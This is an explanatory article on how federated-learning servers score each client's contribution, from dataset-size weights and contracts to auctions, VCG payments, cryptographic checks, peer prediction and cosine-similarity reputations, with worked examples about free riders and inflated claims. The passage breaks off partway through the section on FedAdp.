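# Contribution evaluation in federated learning: how to score each client without seeing its data

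## Federated learning and the problem of scoring its clients

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with their owners. These owners, called clients, may be phones, hospitals or banks. Each client trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends back only the resulting change in the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. A central server merges these changes into a new shared model and sends it out for more training. Researchers at Google coined the name in 2016 for training on phones, which hold photos and typed messages that are good training data but too private or too bulky to upload. Hospitals and banks later adopted the method for records they do not pool for legal or commercial reasons.

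Contribution evaluation assigns each client a contribution score, which measures how much it added to the shared model. The server can use these scores to decide which clients to train with and how much to pay them. Because the server can't inspect the clients' data, every scoring method relies on indirect evidence. The evidence available depends on what the clients and server send each other during training.

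### One round of training

Training runs in rounds. Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, a survey by more than fifty researchers, break a round into five steps:

1. The server selects clients. From a population of phones it samples devices that are idle, charging and on unmetered wi-fi; ten hospitals can all take part every time.
2. The selected clients download the current model, w.
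3. Each client i trains its copy on its own nᵢ records, adjusting the parameters after every small batch to reduce the error on that batch. It ends up with a local model, wᵢ.
4. The client sends the server its update, uᵢ = wᵢ − w, and the server combines the updates by some aggregation rule.
5. The server adds the combined update to w, which gives the model for the next round.

The standard aggregation rule is federated averaging, or FedAvg, which McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) proposed in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. It weights each update by the size of the client's dataset:

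w′ = w + Σᵢ (nᵢ / n) · uᵢ

Here w′ is the new model and n is the total number of records among the round's clients. Take three clients, A, B and C, with 6,000, 3,000 and 1,000 records. Their weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Suppose A's update to one parameter is +0.2, B's is +0.1 and C's is −0.8. The parameter moves by 0.12 + 0.03 − 0.08 = +0.07. With equal weights it would have moved by about −0.17, in the opposite direction. FedAvg's weights are therefore already a crude measure of whose data matter, based on the number of records. Size also affects the updates themselves, because a client with more records works through more batches. With batches of 50 and one pass over the data, A adjusts its copy of the model 120 times and C only 20.

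Averaging whole models doesn't work from arbitrary starting points. McMahan and colleagues trained pairs of digit-recognition models on separate samples of 600 images each. The average of two models was bad if they had started from different random parameters, but if they had started from the same parameters, it had a lower error on the full training set than either model alone. Step 2 gives every client the same start, so the server can average any subset of a round's updates and get a working model, which several scoring methods use.

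### What the server sees

By the end of a round, the server has the clients' updates, their reported dataset sizes, and a list of which clients took part. It cannot see the clients' records, labels or mix of classes. Because it cannot count a client's records or observe its training, it cannot verify the reported size nᵢ or that the update came from training on those records.

Some servers also have a test set, labelled data they can use to measure a model's accuracy. Much of the scoring literature assumes the server has one. Soltani, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Federated Evaluation in Federated Learning*, call this a strong assumption that is impractical in many settings. Even where a test set exists, it may not resemble the clients' data, as *Class-wise Contribution Estimation via Logit Maximization for Federated Learning* (2026) points out. If the test set contains no examples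 of a rare disease, for instance, a hospital that specialises in that disease will appear to add nothing.

The server may not be able to see individual updates either, because they can leak information. In a simple word-count model, for example, McMahan and colleagues note that an update's non-zero entries reveal exactly which words a user typed. Many deployed systems therefore use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the sum of the updates. *Private and Robust Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* (2026) reports finding only three earlier works on scoring clients under secure aggregation.

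### Few organisations or many devices

Federated learning clients fall into two very different settings. In what Avent and colleagues call the cross-silo setting, between 2 and 100 organisations train together. The server can identify each one, almost always reach it and include it in every round. In the cross-device setting, which Google's mobile keyboard uses, the clients are phones or sensors, up to ten billion of them. The server samples perhaps 50 to 5,000 per round, of which 5% or more are expected to drop out, and the same device will probably never take part twice in one training task. The server also has no identifiers for addressing individual devices.

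Scoring happens mostly in cross-silo federated learning because a named hospital can accumulate a score over hundreds of rounds, dispute it and receive money for it. If an anonymous phone appears only once, the server can do little more than decide whether to use its update.

Federations also differ in how the data are divided among clients. In horizontal federated learning, clients hold the same features for different records, such as several banks that each have their own customers' transactions. In vertical federated learning, clients hold different features of the same records. Avent and colleagues give the example of a bank and a retailer in one city with many customers in common, where the bank has their financial data and the retailer has their shopping data. Vertical clients exchange intermediate results instead of full sets of parameters, so the FedAvg formula does not apply. Removing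 a client also takes columns out of the joint table, rather than rows as in the horizontal case. Most work on scoring assumes the horizontal case.

### Why equal treatment fails

By default, a federation gives every client the same reward, a copy of the final model. This invites free riding, in which a client takes the model without contributing anything real to it. *Free-riders in Federated Learning* (2019) describes a client with no usable data that fabricates a plausible update from the shared models it received in earlier rounds. A free rider can also return the model unchanged or send random parameters. Some free riders have data and computing power but withhold them. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) lists privacy concerns among the motives for free riding, along with a lack of data or hardware.

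Suppose a fourth client joins A, B and C, claims 10,000 records and returns the model unchanged. Its update is zero, but its claimed records double n, so every honest update counts for half as much. The free rider slows the training and still receives the model. The larger worry is that honest clients may start to free ride too. Karimireddy, Guo and Jordan (2022), in *Mechanisms that Incentivize Data Sharing in Federated Learning*, modelled clients as rational agents who expect the others to share, and showed that under a naive scheme free riding grows until it wipes out the benefit of sharing.

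Equal rewards are a problem even when every client is honest, because clients contribute unequal data. Their data are usually non-IID, meaning that they come from different distributions. One client may have far more records than another. Class mixes differ too (kangaroo photos come from Australia and from zoos), and the same class can look different from place to place, as a parked car does in a snowy state. Clients may even label identical inputs differently. Under these conditions, rewarding clients by their number of records also fails. Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Contributions Estimation in Federated Learning*, point out that this undervalues a client with a small amount of data that complements everyone else's, since a few such records can raise the shared model's accuracy considerably. They also give an example of the problem with ignoring quantity. If a federation values a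 firm's January transactions as highly as those of its whole first quarter, the firm has no reason to share February and March.

Contribution scores have two main uses, choosing clients and paying them. The server can prefer high scorers in the next round and drop clients whose scores suggest that they are free riders or saboteurs. It can also divide a budget by score, or give higher scorers better versions of the model. Payment matters most where taking part is expensive, which *FedRandom* (Geimer, Fiz Pontiveros and State, 2026) describes as normal in industrial federations of a few data-rich members. The server can use the same score for both decisions, so a client wrongly rated as useless can lose both its pay and its place in training, and the model then loses any information found only in that client's data.

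Existing federations mostly do not score their clients. For *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice*, Kuo, Yadav and Smith (2025) interviewed 21 people who build, study or use cross-silo systems. The interviewees worried about fairness, since the clients with the least or worst data often stand to gain the most from a shared model. But the federations dealt with this by admitting organisations of similar size, asking roughly equal contributions of each, and putting the terms in a legal contract. Clients and platforms did not actively consider contribution estimation. In the one real-world case that came up, academic researchers ran the estimate on a system separate from the clients' network. These findings make scoring less urgent, but scores would still be worth having where admitting only organisations of similar size excludes a small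 clinic with unusual patients.

### Five families of methods, or three, or six

Shi, Yu and Leung (2021), in *Towards Fairness-Aware Federated Learning*, sorted the methods for scoring clients into five families:

- Self-reported information: the server scores what a client states about itself, such as the size, quality and collection cost of its data or the computing power it commits.
- Individual evaluation: the server scores the client's own performance, for instance its local model's accuracy on a test set or the resemblance between its update and the combined one.
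- Utility games: the server measures how much the group's result changes when the client joins or leaves.
- Shapley value: the server averages that change over every order in which the clients could have joined.
- Empirical methods: the server fits a small model that predicts accuracy from the amount of data each client supplies, and takes the scores from what the model has learned.

The families in this list overlap, and other papers group the methods differently. The Shapley value is itself a rule for dividing the proceeds of a utility game. *GTG-Shapley* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes it as one of three common profit-sharing schemes for such games but still gives it a separate family. That paper counts four families, with none for empirical methods. *ACE* (Xu, Jia and colleagues, 2024), which is about clients that inflate their scores, puts the Shapley value and the other games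 in a single "game theory" family and counts three. The only empirical method in Shi and colleagues' survey, FedCCEA, learns from the accuracy of trial runs with varying amounts of each client's data, which is close to the information a utility game uses.

Researchers also classify the same scheme differently. Shi and colleagues file FMore, an auction designed by Zeng and colleagues, under individual evaluation, although its server ranks clients by the resources and prices in their own bids. Xu and colleagues put it under self-reporting, which seems to fit better.

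Soltani and colleagues also count four families but divide them differently, into data-level information, model utility, Shapley values and statistical metrics. By "utility" they mostly mean the loss or accuracy of a single client's model, whereas in game theory the word refers to the worth of a whole group. The same method can therefore appear under different headings. For example, Wang and colleagues proposed in 2019 to delete one client's records, retrain, and compare the two models. Soltani and colleagues list this method under statistical metrics, while *Recent Advances on Federated Learning* (2023), which reuses Shi's headings, lists it under utility games. *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning* (2026) has six types, including reputation systems and peer prediction, which tries to make clients report truthfully without any ground truth to check them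 against. Because the classifications vary, a reader judging a scoring scheme needs to know what the server measured before giving weight to the family name.

To compare scoring methods experimentally, Chen and colleagues describe each one by three choices rather than assigning it to a family. The first is the utility, a function v(S) that assigns a number to every coalition S, meaning any subset of the clients. It is usually the test accuracy of the model that S would train, and v of the empty coalition is zero. The second is the sharing rule, which turns the utilities of coalitions into one score per client. They compare four rules: the client's utility alone, the loss in utility when it leaves the full group, the Shapley value, and the least core, which minimizes the largest shortfall between a coalition's utility and its members' total score. The third is the shortcut used to avoid computing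 v for every coalition, which may require training a model for each one. Common shortcuts sample some of the coalitions, reuse updates from the main training run, or skip calculations that would hardly change the answer.

Analyzing a method's choices separately is more useful, because each can go wrong independently. For example, a correct Shapley calculation still gives biased scores if the test set is biased.

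### A federation of three clients

Clients A, B and C from the FedAvg example show how much the scores depend on the choice of utility. Suppose A and B hold similar data, while C holds examples of a class that is rare elsewhere. The invented figures below give each coalition's record count and its utility, in points of test accuracy above an untrained model.

| Coalition | Records | Utility v(S) |
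|---|---|---|
| nobody | 0 | 0 |
| A | 6,000 | 60 |
| B | 3,000 | 50 |
| C | 1,000 | 20 |
| A and B | 9,000 | 64 |
| A and C | 7,000 | 78 |
| B and C | 4,000 | 70 |
| A, B and C | 10,000 | 80 |

B and C together, with 4,000 records, train a better model than A and B do with 9,000. C is nearly useless alone, because a model trained almost entirely on a rare class fails on most of the test set, but C improves the model of every coalition it joins.

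If the server uses the number of records as its utility, adding B to any coalition adds exactly 3,000. B's own utility, the loss when it leaves and its Shapley value are then all 3,000. If the utility is accuracy, these three rules give B different scores. B adds 50 points when it starts alone or joins C, 4 when it joins A, and 2 when it joins A and C together. C adds between 16 and 20 points, while A adds anywhere from 60, when it starts alone, down to 10, when it joins B and C. The three clients together reach 80 points, and B's share depends on which of its additions the sharing rule counts and how heavily it weights them.

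## Self-reported information: asking clients what they bring

Scoring clients takes the least computation when the server asks them what they have. It can do this before training starts, without a test set or any model updates. Clients may declare the size, quality and cost of their data, as well as the computing power and bandwidth they will commit. The server converts each declaration into a score using a rule it announced beforehand. The score may be a share of a total, the item a client picks from a price list, or its rank among competing bids. The server then trains with the clients it wants and pays them accordingly.

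A client's report can be wrong because the client lies or because it doesn't know the truth. A hospital can count its scans exactly and still not know how many are mislabeled. Shi and colleagues point out that self-report methods assume clients are both truthful and able to judge their own situation.

### Shares by dataset size

The simplest rule gives client i the score nᵢ / n, the number of records it declares divided by the total declared by all clients. These scores are also the FedAvg weights, so a server that runs FedAvg already has them. If clients A, B and C declare 6,000, 3,000 and 1,000 records, their scores are 60, 30 and 10 percent.

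There is a good argument for weighting clients by their number of records when all clients draw their data from the same distribution. An honest client's update is then a noisy estimate of the update that unlimited data would give. *A Huber Loss Minimization Approach to Byzantine Robust Federated Learning* (2023) notes that the typical error of this estimate is inversely proportional to the square root of the client's number of records, nᵢ. Its variance is therefore proportional to 1/nᵢ. The most precise average weights each estimate by the inverse of its variance, and so in proportion to nᵢ.

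The argument fails when clients' data differ. In the accuracy table for A, B and C, the full federation reaches 80 points and loses 16 if C leaves but only 2 if B leaves. The size rule still scores B three times as high as C, because it counts C's records of a rare class the same as any others. The rule also ignores data quality. *A Comprehensive Survey of Incentive Mechanism for Federated Learning* (Zeng, Zeng and colleagues, 2021) calls dataset size the simplest measure of contribution and finds it in many schemes, but warns that a large number of poor records may not improve the model at all. The section on testing scores covers how well size tracks other measures in experiments.

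The rule is also easy to cheat, because the server can't verify a reported size. If B claims 9,000 records instead of 3,000, the total rises to 16,000 and the shares become 37.5, 56.25 and 6.25 percent. B's share nearly doubles, and A and C each lose three eighths of theirs. With the updates from the FedAvg example (+0.2, +0.1 and −0.8), the model parameter moves by about +0.081 instead of +0.07, because the false claim dilutes C's update. *Challenges and Approaches for Mitigating Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (2021) calls this a weight attack and considers two versions, in which attackers with very little data may claim as much as everybody else, or attackers with an ordinary amount may claim far more.

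### Menus of contracts

A server can offer clients a choice that reveals how good their data are, instead of asking them directly. Kang, Xiong and colleagues (2019), in *Incentive Design for Efficient Federated Learning in Mobile Networks*, borrowed this idea from contract theory, the branch of economics about deals in which one side knows more than the other. Their server posts a menu in which each item pairs a processor speed f with a reward R, and each phone picks one item or none.

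The menu works because good data make training cheaper. In the model of Kang and colleagues, a client with better data needs fewer passes over them to reach a given accuracy, so it uses less energy at any speed. Its profit is

R − k·f²/θ − E

where θ is the quality of its data, E is the energy for sending the update, and k collects constants such as the chip's efficiency and the number of records. Take k = 1 and E = 0, and suppose there are weak clients with θ = 1 and strong ones with θ = 2. Speed f then costs a weak client f² and a strong one f²/2. The server offers speed 2 for a reward of 4, or speed 4 for a reward of 11. A weak client breaks even on the slow item and would lose 5 on the fast one. A strong client earns 2 on the slow item and 3 on the fast one. Each picks the item meant for it, and the server learns which is which without asking.

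The menu must satisfy individual rationality, which means that no client loses money by taking its own item, and incentive compatibility, which means that no client does better with another's. With many types of client, these conditions produce many constraints, but Kang and colleagues show that it is enough for the lowest type to break even and for no type to prefer the item just below its own. In the example, the second constraint forces the server to pay strong clients at least 10 for work that costs them 8, since they could make a profit of 2 on the slow item. The speeds determine the rewards, so the server chooses the speeds that maximize its own profit within a budget. It doesn't know any client's type, but it has to know how common each type is, which Kang and colleagues assume it has learned from past observation.

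They simulated 100 clients of ten equally common types on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The plotted clients, of types 2, 4, 6 and 8, each earned most from the item designed for their type. The server also made more profit than in a Stackelberg game, where one side (here the server) moves first and the others respond. Usually the server offers a price for computing power and clients decide how much to sell. Shi and colleagues describe a variant in which clients name their price per unit of processor power, and their best strategy is to name it truthfully.

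In this example, a single price costs the server more than the menu does. At 4 per unit of speed, a weak client's best choice is speed 2 and a strong client's is speed 4, the same speeds they chose under the menu. But the server now pays them 8 and 16, a total of 24, compared with 15 under the menu.

Neither design checks the work. The proof covers which item a client picks, assuming that it then makes as many passes as its data require. A weak client that takes the fast item and skips most of the passes avoids the computation that was supposed to deter it. Kang and colleagues would withhold its pay and blacklist it, which works only if the server notices. Follow-up work therefore adds a record of past behaviour. *Incentive Mechanisms for Federated Learning* (2021) describes a scheme that keeps clients' reputations on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party can alter. Research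 on contracts continues, most recently in *A Renegotiable contract-theoretic incentive mechanism for Federated learning* (2025). Another gap, which matters for C, is that the basic menu rewards accurate and reliable data but pays nothing extra for data that nobody else has.

### Auctions with a scoring rule

In an auction the clients name their own terms. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *FMore*, run one at the start of every training round. The server broadcasts a scoring rule, and each client replies with a sealed bid that states the resources it offers, q, and the price it asks, p. Its score is

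S(q, p) = s(q) − p

where s(q) is what those resources are worth to the server. The K highest scorers train, and each receives the price it asked.

The choice of s determines what the server buys. A weighted sum suits resources that can replace each other, such as different kinds of processor. A minimum suits resources that are useless without each other, such as bandwidth and computing power. Zeng and colleagues give an example with data and bandwidth, both rescaled from 0 to 1, in which s is half the smaller value. A client offering the maximum of both at a price of 0.3 scores 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. Another client offers 4,000 records and 80 megabits, which rescale to 0.75 and 0.79, at a price of 0.15. It ranks higher, with a score of 0.375 − 0.15 = 0.225.

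Clients have a reason to ask for more than their costs, since they receive what they ask. In equilibrium, according to Zeng and colleagues, a client first picks the resources that maximize s(q) minus its own cost, and then asks

p = cost + ∫₀ᵘ g(x)/g(u) dx

where u is that maximum and g(x) is the chance that a client with a maximum of x would win. The integral is the client's profit margin. It shrinks as more clients bid and grows as the server accepts more winners.

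On a cluster of 31 machines, the auction reached 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, in 8 rounds, while random selection took almost 17. The machines delivered what they had bid, so the gain shows what a server can achieve by choosing well when its information is accurate. It does not show that the server can get accurate information.

Three new clients, D, E and F, show what a false bid does when the server accepts two winners.

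| Client | Quality offered | Price asked | Score | Score if F claims quality 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 10 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| E | 8 | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| F | 5 | 1 | 4 | 8 |

With honest bids, D and E win and the server gains 6 + 7 = 13. If F claims quality 9, it displaces D and the expected gain rises to 8 + 7 = 15. But F still delivers quality 5, so the actual gain is 4 + 7 = 11.

Zeng and colleagues prove that their auction is incentive compatible, meaning that a client gains nothing by making a false declaration. But the proof only considers a client that declares less than it has, which lowers its score. They rule out F's lie by assuming that clients provide what they bid, and they suggest a blacklist for those that don't. A blacklist is plausible for bandwidth, since the server can time how long an update takes to arrive, but much less so for data.

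### Payments that reward honest bids

Auction theory has a standard cure for inflated prices, the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism. It accepts the bids that maximize the total surplus, which is the value of what the clients provide minus their costs. It then pays each winner

payment = S − S₋ᵢ + cᵢ

where S is the surplus with everyone present, S₋ᵢ is the best surplus without client i, and cᵢ is the cost that the client reported. Suppose the prices in the table are true costs. With honest bids S is 13. Without D, the server would take E and F for a surplus of 11, so D receives 13 − 11 + 4 = 6. That is exactly the highest price at which D would still have won. If D reports a cost of 5 instead of 4, S falls to 12 and the payment is 12 − 11 + 5 = 6 again. If it reports 7, it loses to F. Lying about costs gains it nothing.

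A client can still profit by lying about its quality. If F claims quality 9 but reports its true cost of 1, the surplus appears to be 15, compared with 13 without F. F receives 15 − 13 + 1 = 3 and makes a profit of 2, whereas it would have earned nothing by being honest.

Cong, Yu and colleagues (2020) adapt this mechanism to federated learning in *A VCG-based Fair Incentive Mechanism for Federated Learning*. They prove that a client does best by reporting its quality and costs truthfully, but one step of the proof assumes that no client can report more quality than it owns. Their mechanism, Fair-VCG, therefore gives clients an incentive to offer all their data and report their real costs. Preventing them from exaggerating their quality requires another safeguard. They also say that a real server would need a separate module to evaluate each client's contribution to the model, to estimate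 how much revenue its data bring in. Fair-VCG cannot replace contribution scores because it needs them to set payments.

The "fair" part is a second payment, which a small neural network learns to set so that clients earn similar amounts per unit of quality and the total stays within the revenue. Cong and colleagues tested it on ten simulated clients with made-up revenue and cost functions. When all ten had the same quality but different costs, the server accepted the six cheapest and paid them about 1.01 each, but it also paid the four it rejected about 0.34 each. In a rare case where everyone's costs were high, the payments exceeded the revenue. Anyone adopting the scheme should consider whether to pay rejected clients, since this could attract clients who come only for that payment.

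VCG payments can also apply to the updates themselves. *Faithful Edge Federated Learning* (2021) considers charging each client for the harm it does to the others, meaning their loss on the shared model minus their loss on the best model they could train without it. Computing this directly takes an extra training run for every client, so the paper designs approximations.

### Checking what clients declare

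The simplest safeguard is to limit the influence a client can gain by overstating its size. *Towards Realistic Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (Portnoy and Hendler, 2020) does this by truncating the reported weights. Suppose the server counts at most 5,000 records per client. If B falsely claims 9,000, it gets 5,000 of 11,000 counted records, or 45 percent of the weight instead of 56. The cap works without any evidence about the clients' data, but it also counts A at 5,000 records, or 45 percent, when A really has 6,000. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues, 2026) replaces fixed weights with ones that adapt during training.

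A server that sees individual updates can also check each client's claimed dataset size against its update. An honest client's error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of its number of records, so a client that claims a lot of data should send an update close to most of the others. *A Huber Loss Minimization Approach to Byzantine Robust Federated Learning* uses this in aggregation by tolerating less deviation from clients with larger datasets. If the tolerance follows the same square-root law, a client that triples its claimed size reduces the deviation it is allowed by a factor of about 1.7. The check only works if clients have similar data, because a large hospital with unusual patients would appear to have overstated its size.

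Commitments make it harder for a client to change its report later. *Towards Verifiable Federated Learning*, a survey by Zhang and Yu, describes a scheme in which each client periodically computes a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of every record. The client combines the hashes pairwise until one remains (a structure called a Merkle tree) and stores that one on a blockchain. In a dispute, the server compares the client's data with the stored hash. Another scheme logs the size of each dataset with a timestamp. The survey notes that both schemes make information available for checking but don't specify how to check it. Neither scheme stops a client from committing to 9,000 fabricated records instead of 3,000 real ones.

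Two further tools verify computation. TrustFL, which Zhang and Yu also cover, has clients train inside trusted execution environments, isolated parts of a processor that sign their output. Clients state which rounds they have completed before the server picks a random one to check, so they can't do the work only when they expect an inspection. The other tool is a zero-knowledge proof, which lets one party convince another that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the data. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, by Kairouz and colleagues, reports that such proofs can be a few hundred bytes long and take milliseconds to verify, however large the statement.

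Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Knowledge Federated Learning*, use such proofs to make a self-reported score trustworthy:

1. The server trains a benchmark model on a small, clean dataset of its own and sends it to every client.
2. Each client trains its local model and computes the cosine similarity between the two, a measure of how closely they point in the same direction.
3. The client sends a proof that it computed the score correctly, along with a hash of its model. The model itself stays with the client for now.
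4. The server verifies the proofs, ranks the clients, and asks only the best for their models, which saves bandwidth.

This requires a third party that everyone trusts to generate the cryptographic keys, a server dataset that represents the task, and honest training, which Wang and colleagues leave to a separate set of proofs. Without those proofs, a client with no data could return the benchmark itself and prove a perfect score. *ZKP-FedEval* (2025) also applies proofs to the evaluation step, using a lighter, threshold-based protocol. In all these schemes, the proof covers the computation but not whether the records describe anything real, which must be taken on trust.

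### Paying clients for agreeing with each other

Peer prediction compares clients' reports with one another, so it doesn't need ground truth. In *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning* (2026), each client reports the labels its model gives to a shared public dataset. If there is no such dataset, the client reports the sign of each parameter's change in its update, plus for an increase and minus for a decrease.

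The server pairs up clients. For each parameter it scores, it adds 1 to both clients' scores if their signs match. It then picks two other parameters, compares one client's sign on the first with the other client's sign on the second, and subtracts 1 if they match, to correct for chance agreement. Suppose plus and minus are equally common and two honest clients agree on 80% of the parameters. They would match on 50% by chance, so each scores 0.3 per parameter on average. A client that sends random signs, or only pluses, matches half the time in both comparisons and averages 0. One that trains properly and then reverses every sign matches 20% of the time and averages −0.3.

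The older method, correlated agreement, fails on that last client. Its server first uses all the reports to estimate which pairs of answers occur together more often than chance, then rewards those pairs. If a client reliably sends the opposite of what its peers send, plus and minus become such a pair, and the saboteur gets the full reward. The new rule rewards only identical answers. It also needs no estimate, so its computation grows in proportion to the number of clients, rather than to the square of that number as in the older method.

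The rule assumes that identical answers are positively correlated between clients and different answers negatively correlated, which for signs means that each client is right more often than wrong. It also assumes that clients' errors are independent of each other. More than half the clients must be honest, because a group that all reversed their signs together would earn as much as a truthful one. The paper proves that the rule tolerates any dishonest minority when there are two equally common answers and errors are symmetric.

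In tests on language models, clients trained small add-on modules in four subject areas. Free riders received rewards near zero, and sign reversers received strongly negative ones. The method also ran on a real circuit board production line with five clients and 672 images, where it gave a lower reward to the client with poor data.

Rewarding agreement works awkwardly for a client like C. In the FedAvg example, A and B both sent a positive update for the parameter and C sent a negative one, so C matches neither of them and loses money. The paper argues that uneven data seldom break the method's assumptions, and its tests on MNIST and on news articles support that, even where clients held very different mixes of classes. If the assumptions hold, C can't earn more by sending something other than its true update, but that doesn't ensure that C earns what its data are worth. The best evidence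 on whether rewards reflect the value of the data comes from a small digit-recognition model, where the new rewards were closer to the exact Shapley values than the older method's in all five settings, including one with skewed classes.

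## Individual evaluation: scoring each client's update by itself

Once the clients have trained, the server can score their updates instead of their declarations. Individual evaluation scores each client separately, either by testing its model or by comparing its update with a reference. Both methods take little computation. With ten clients, the server runs ten tests or ten vector comparisons per round, whereas testing every coalition would take 1,023 tests. Neither method works under ordinary secure aggregation, because the server has to see each update separately.

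### Testing a client's model on the server's data

The simplest score is standalone accuracy. Each client trains a model on only its own data, and the server scores that model on its own test set. In the federation of A, B and C, the clients score 60, 50 and 20. These scores add up to 130, but the joint model gains only 80 points, because A and B learn mostly the same things and each gets full credit for them. A server that paid a fixed price per point would overspend by more than 60 percent.

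The server can turn the scores into shares of about 46, 38 and 15 percent. This corrects the total, but C still ranks last, even though removing C hurts the joint model most.

Standalone training requires an extra training run from each client, so most methods instead test the client's local model from an ordinary round. This measures something different, because the local model starts from the shared one and its accuracy also reflects other clients' updates from earlier rounds. If the shared model has reached 78% accuracy, a free rider that returns it unchanged scores 78%, while C, whose training pulls the model towards a rare class, may score less. Subtracting the shared model's accuracy gives the free rider zero, but it may give C a negative score. Gauntlet, a system covered in the section on choosing and paying clients, scores updates by this kind of before-and-after difference.

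### Comparing the directions of updates

The server can also treat each update as an arrow in a space with one dimension per parameter. The cosine similarity of two such arrows, u and v, is

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Here u · v is the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖u‖ is the length of u, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The result is 1 when u and v point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Length cancels out, so a client can't raise its score just by multiplying its update by ten.

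This example uses a model with two parameters. The clients' changes to the first parameter come from the FedAvg example, and their changes to the second are invented. FedAvg's weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 give a combined update of (0.07, 0.39), whose length is about 0.396. C's update, (−0.8, 0.6), has length 1, so its similarity to the combined update is (−0.8 × 0.07 + 0.6 × 0.39) / 0.396 = 0.45.

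| Client | Update | Similarity to the combined update | Similarity to a server update, C's class missing | Similarity to a server update, C's class well represented | Points lost if the client leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.2, 0.4) | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.45 | 10 |
| B | (0.1, 0.3) | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.57 | 2 |
| C | (−0.8, 0.6) | 0.45 | 0 | 0.96 | 16 |

Similarity to the combined update ranks the clients B, A, C, the reverse of their ranking by how much the federation loses when each one leaves. These updates are invented, and real ones may behave differently, but the formula doesn't prevent such a reversal. The argument for cosine similarity is that a small step along an update reduces the shared loss in proportion to how far the update points in the direction of steepest descent. However, the combined update is only a stand-in for that direction, and the clients with the most records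 largely determine it.

In *FLTrust* (2020), a defence against malicious clients, the server computes its own reference update in every round by training on about 100 clean examples it has collected. Google, for instance, collects such data by having employees type on its keyboard. A client's trust score is the cosine similarity between its update and the server's, with negative values set to zero. The server then rescales the client updates to the length of its own and averages them, weighted by trust score.

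The fourth and fifth columns of the table show how much the clients' weights depend on the server's examples. If the examples include none of C's class, the server's update might be (0.3, 0.4). C's update is at a right angle to it, so C gets no weight. If they include many of that class, the server's update might be (−0.3, 0.4), and C ranks first. In the tests in *FLTrust*, the method was effective as long as the server's examples did not differ too much from the overall training data.

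### Turning rounds into a reputation

A score from a single round is noisy, so many servers combine scores over time into a reputation. Lyu, Xu and Wang (2020), in *Collaborative Fairness in Federated Learning*, built a system called CFFL in which clients earn better or worse versions of the model. In each round, the server does the following:

1. It adds client i's update to a copy of the model and measures the accuracy aᵢ on a validation set, labelled data that it uses during training.
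2. It divides aᵢ by the sum of all clients' accuracies and passes the result through the hyperbolic sine, sinh, a function that widens the gaps between high and low values.
3. It updates the client's reputation, rᵢ, by the formula

   rᵢ(t) = 0.5 · rᵢ(t−1) + 0.5 · sinh(5 · aᵢ(t) / Σⱼ aⱼ(t))

   and rescales all the reputations so that they add up to 1.
4. It removes any client whose reputation is below a threshold. This is a third of an equal share in the tests with unequal dataset sizes and a sixth in those with unequal numbers of classes.
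5. It sends each client a part of the combined update, larger for a higher reputation. The size of this part also depends on the client's number of records or classes, which the server can't check.

Suppose the accuracies of A, B and C were 60, 50 and 20 in every round. The sinh values would be 4.98, 3.35 and 0.85, and the reputations would settle at 54, 37 and 9 percent. With three clients, the thresholds are 11 and 5.6 percent. C would be expelled under the 11 percent threshold, even though losing it would hurt the model most. Under the 5.6 percent threshold, C would stay but receive the smallest part of the update.

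The two factors of 0.5 are also misleading, because the latest round counts at least five times as much as all earlier rounds combined. The old reputations add up to 1, but the sinh values always add up to at least 5. To split the weight evenly, the server must rescale the sinh values before combining them with the old reputations.

Lyu and colleagues tested CFFL on MNIST with 5, 10 and 20 clients. With 12,000 images divided unequally among 20 clients, the best client's model reached 93.25% accuracy, compared with 90.64% when that client trained alone and 96.26% under FedAvg. On Adult, a set of census records used to predict income, the gain over training alone was under one percentage point. CFFL also removed, early in training, a free rider that uploaded random values. The tests did not include a free rider that returns the model unchanged, which is harder to catch with an accuracy test.

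They measured fairness by the correlation between each client's standalone accuracy and the accuracy of the model it received, which was between 0.96 and 1.00 on MNIST. But standalone accuracy is itself an individual evaluation, so a high correlation shows that clients who do well alone get good models, and by that standard C deserves the worst one. The tests also didn't include a client like C. When five clients held 1, 3, 5, 7 and 10 digit classes, the last client held all of them, so no other client had a class to itself.

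Xu and Lyu (2020), in *A Reputation Mechanism Is All You Need*, removed the validation set. Their server weights the updates by reputation, combines them, and moves each client's reputation slightly towards its similarity to the result:

rᵢ(t) = 0.95 · rᵢ(t−1) + 0.05 · cos(combined update, uᵢ)

With ten clients holding different numbers of digit classes, the clients' final models averaged 73% accuracy, compared with 53% for both standalone training and FedAvg, and 34% for CFFL. In the original CFFL tests with unequal classes, every client did better than when it trained alone. The two papers used different networks, so anyone considering CFFL should first compare it with standalone training on their own task.

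This reputation formula also creates a feedback loop, since clients with high reputations have more influence on the update that the server uses to score every client. Xu and Lyu trained five honest clients alongside 2, 5 or 10 others that labelled images of 1 as 7. In almost all of these runs, the honest clients' reputations fell below the threshold and only the mislabelling clients were left.

### Weighting updates by their angle

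Wu and Wang (2021), in *Fast-Convergent Federated Learning With Adaptive Weighting*, use similarity to set the aggregation weights directly. Their method, FedAdp, computes the angle θᵢ between each client's update and the FedAvg combination, which is the arccosine of their cosine similarity. It then averages the client's angles over all rounds so far, which gives the smoothed angle θ̃ᵢ:

θ̃ᵢ(t) = ((t−1)/t) · θ̃ᵢ(t−1) + (1/t) · θᵢ(t)

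A decreasing function turns this angle, in radians, into a contribution score, and the weight depends on both the score and the number of records:

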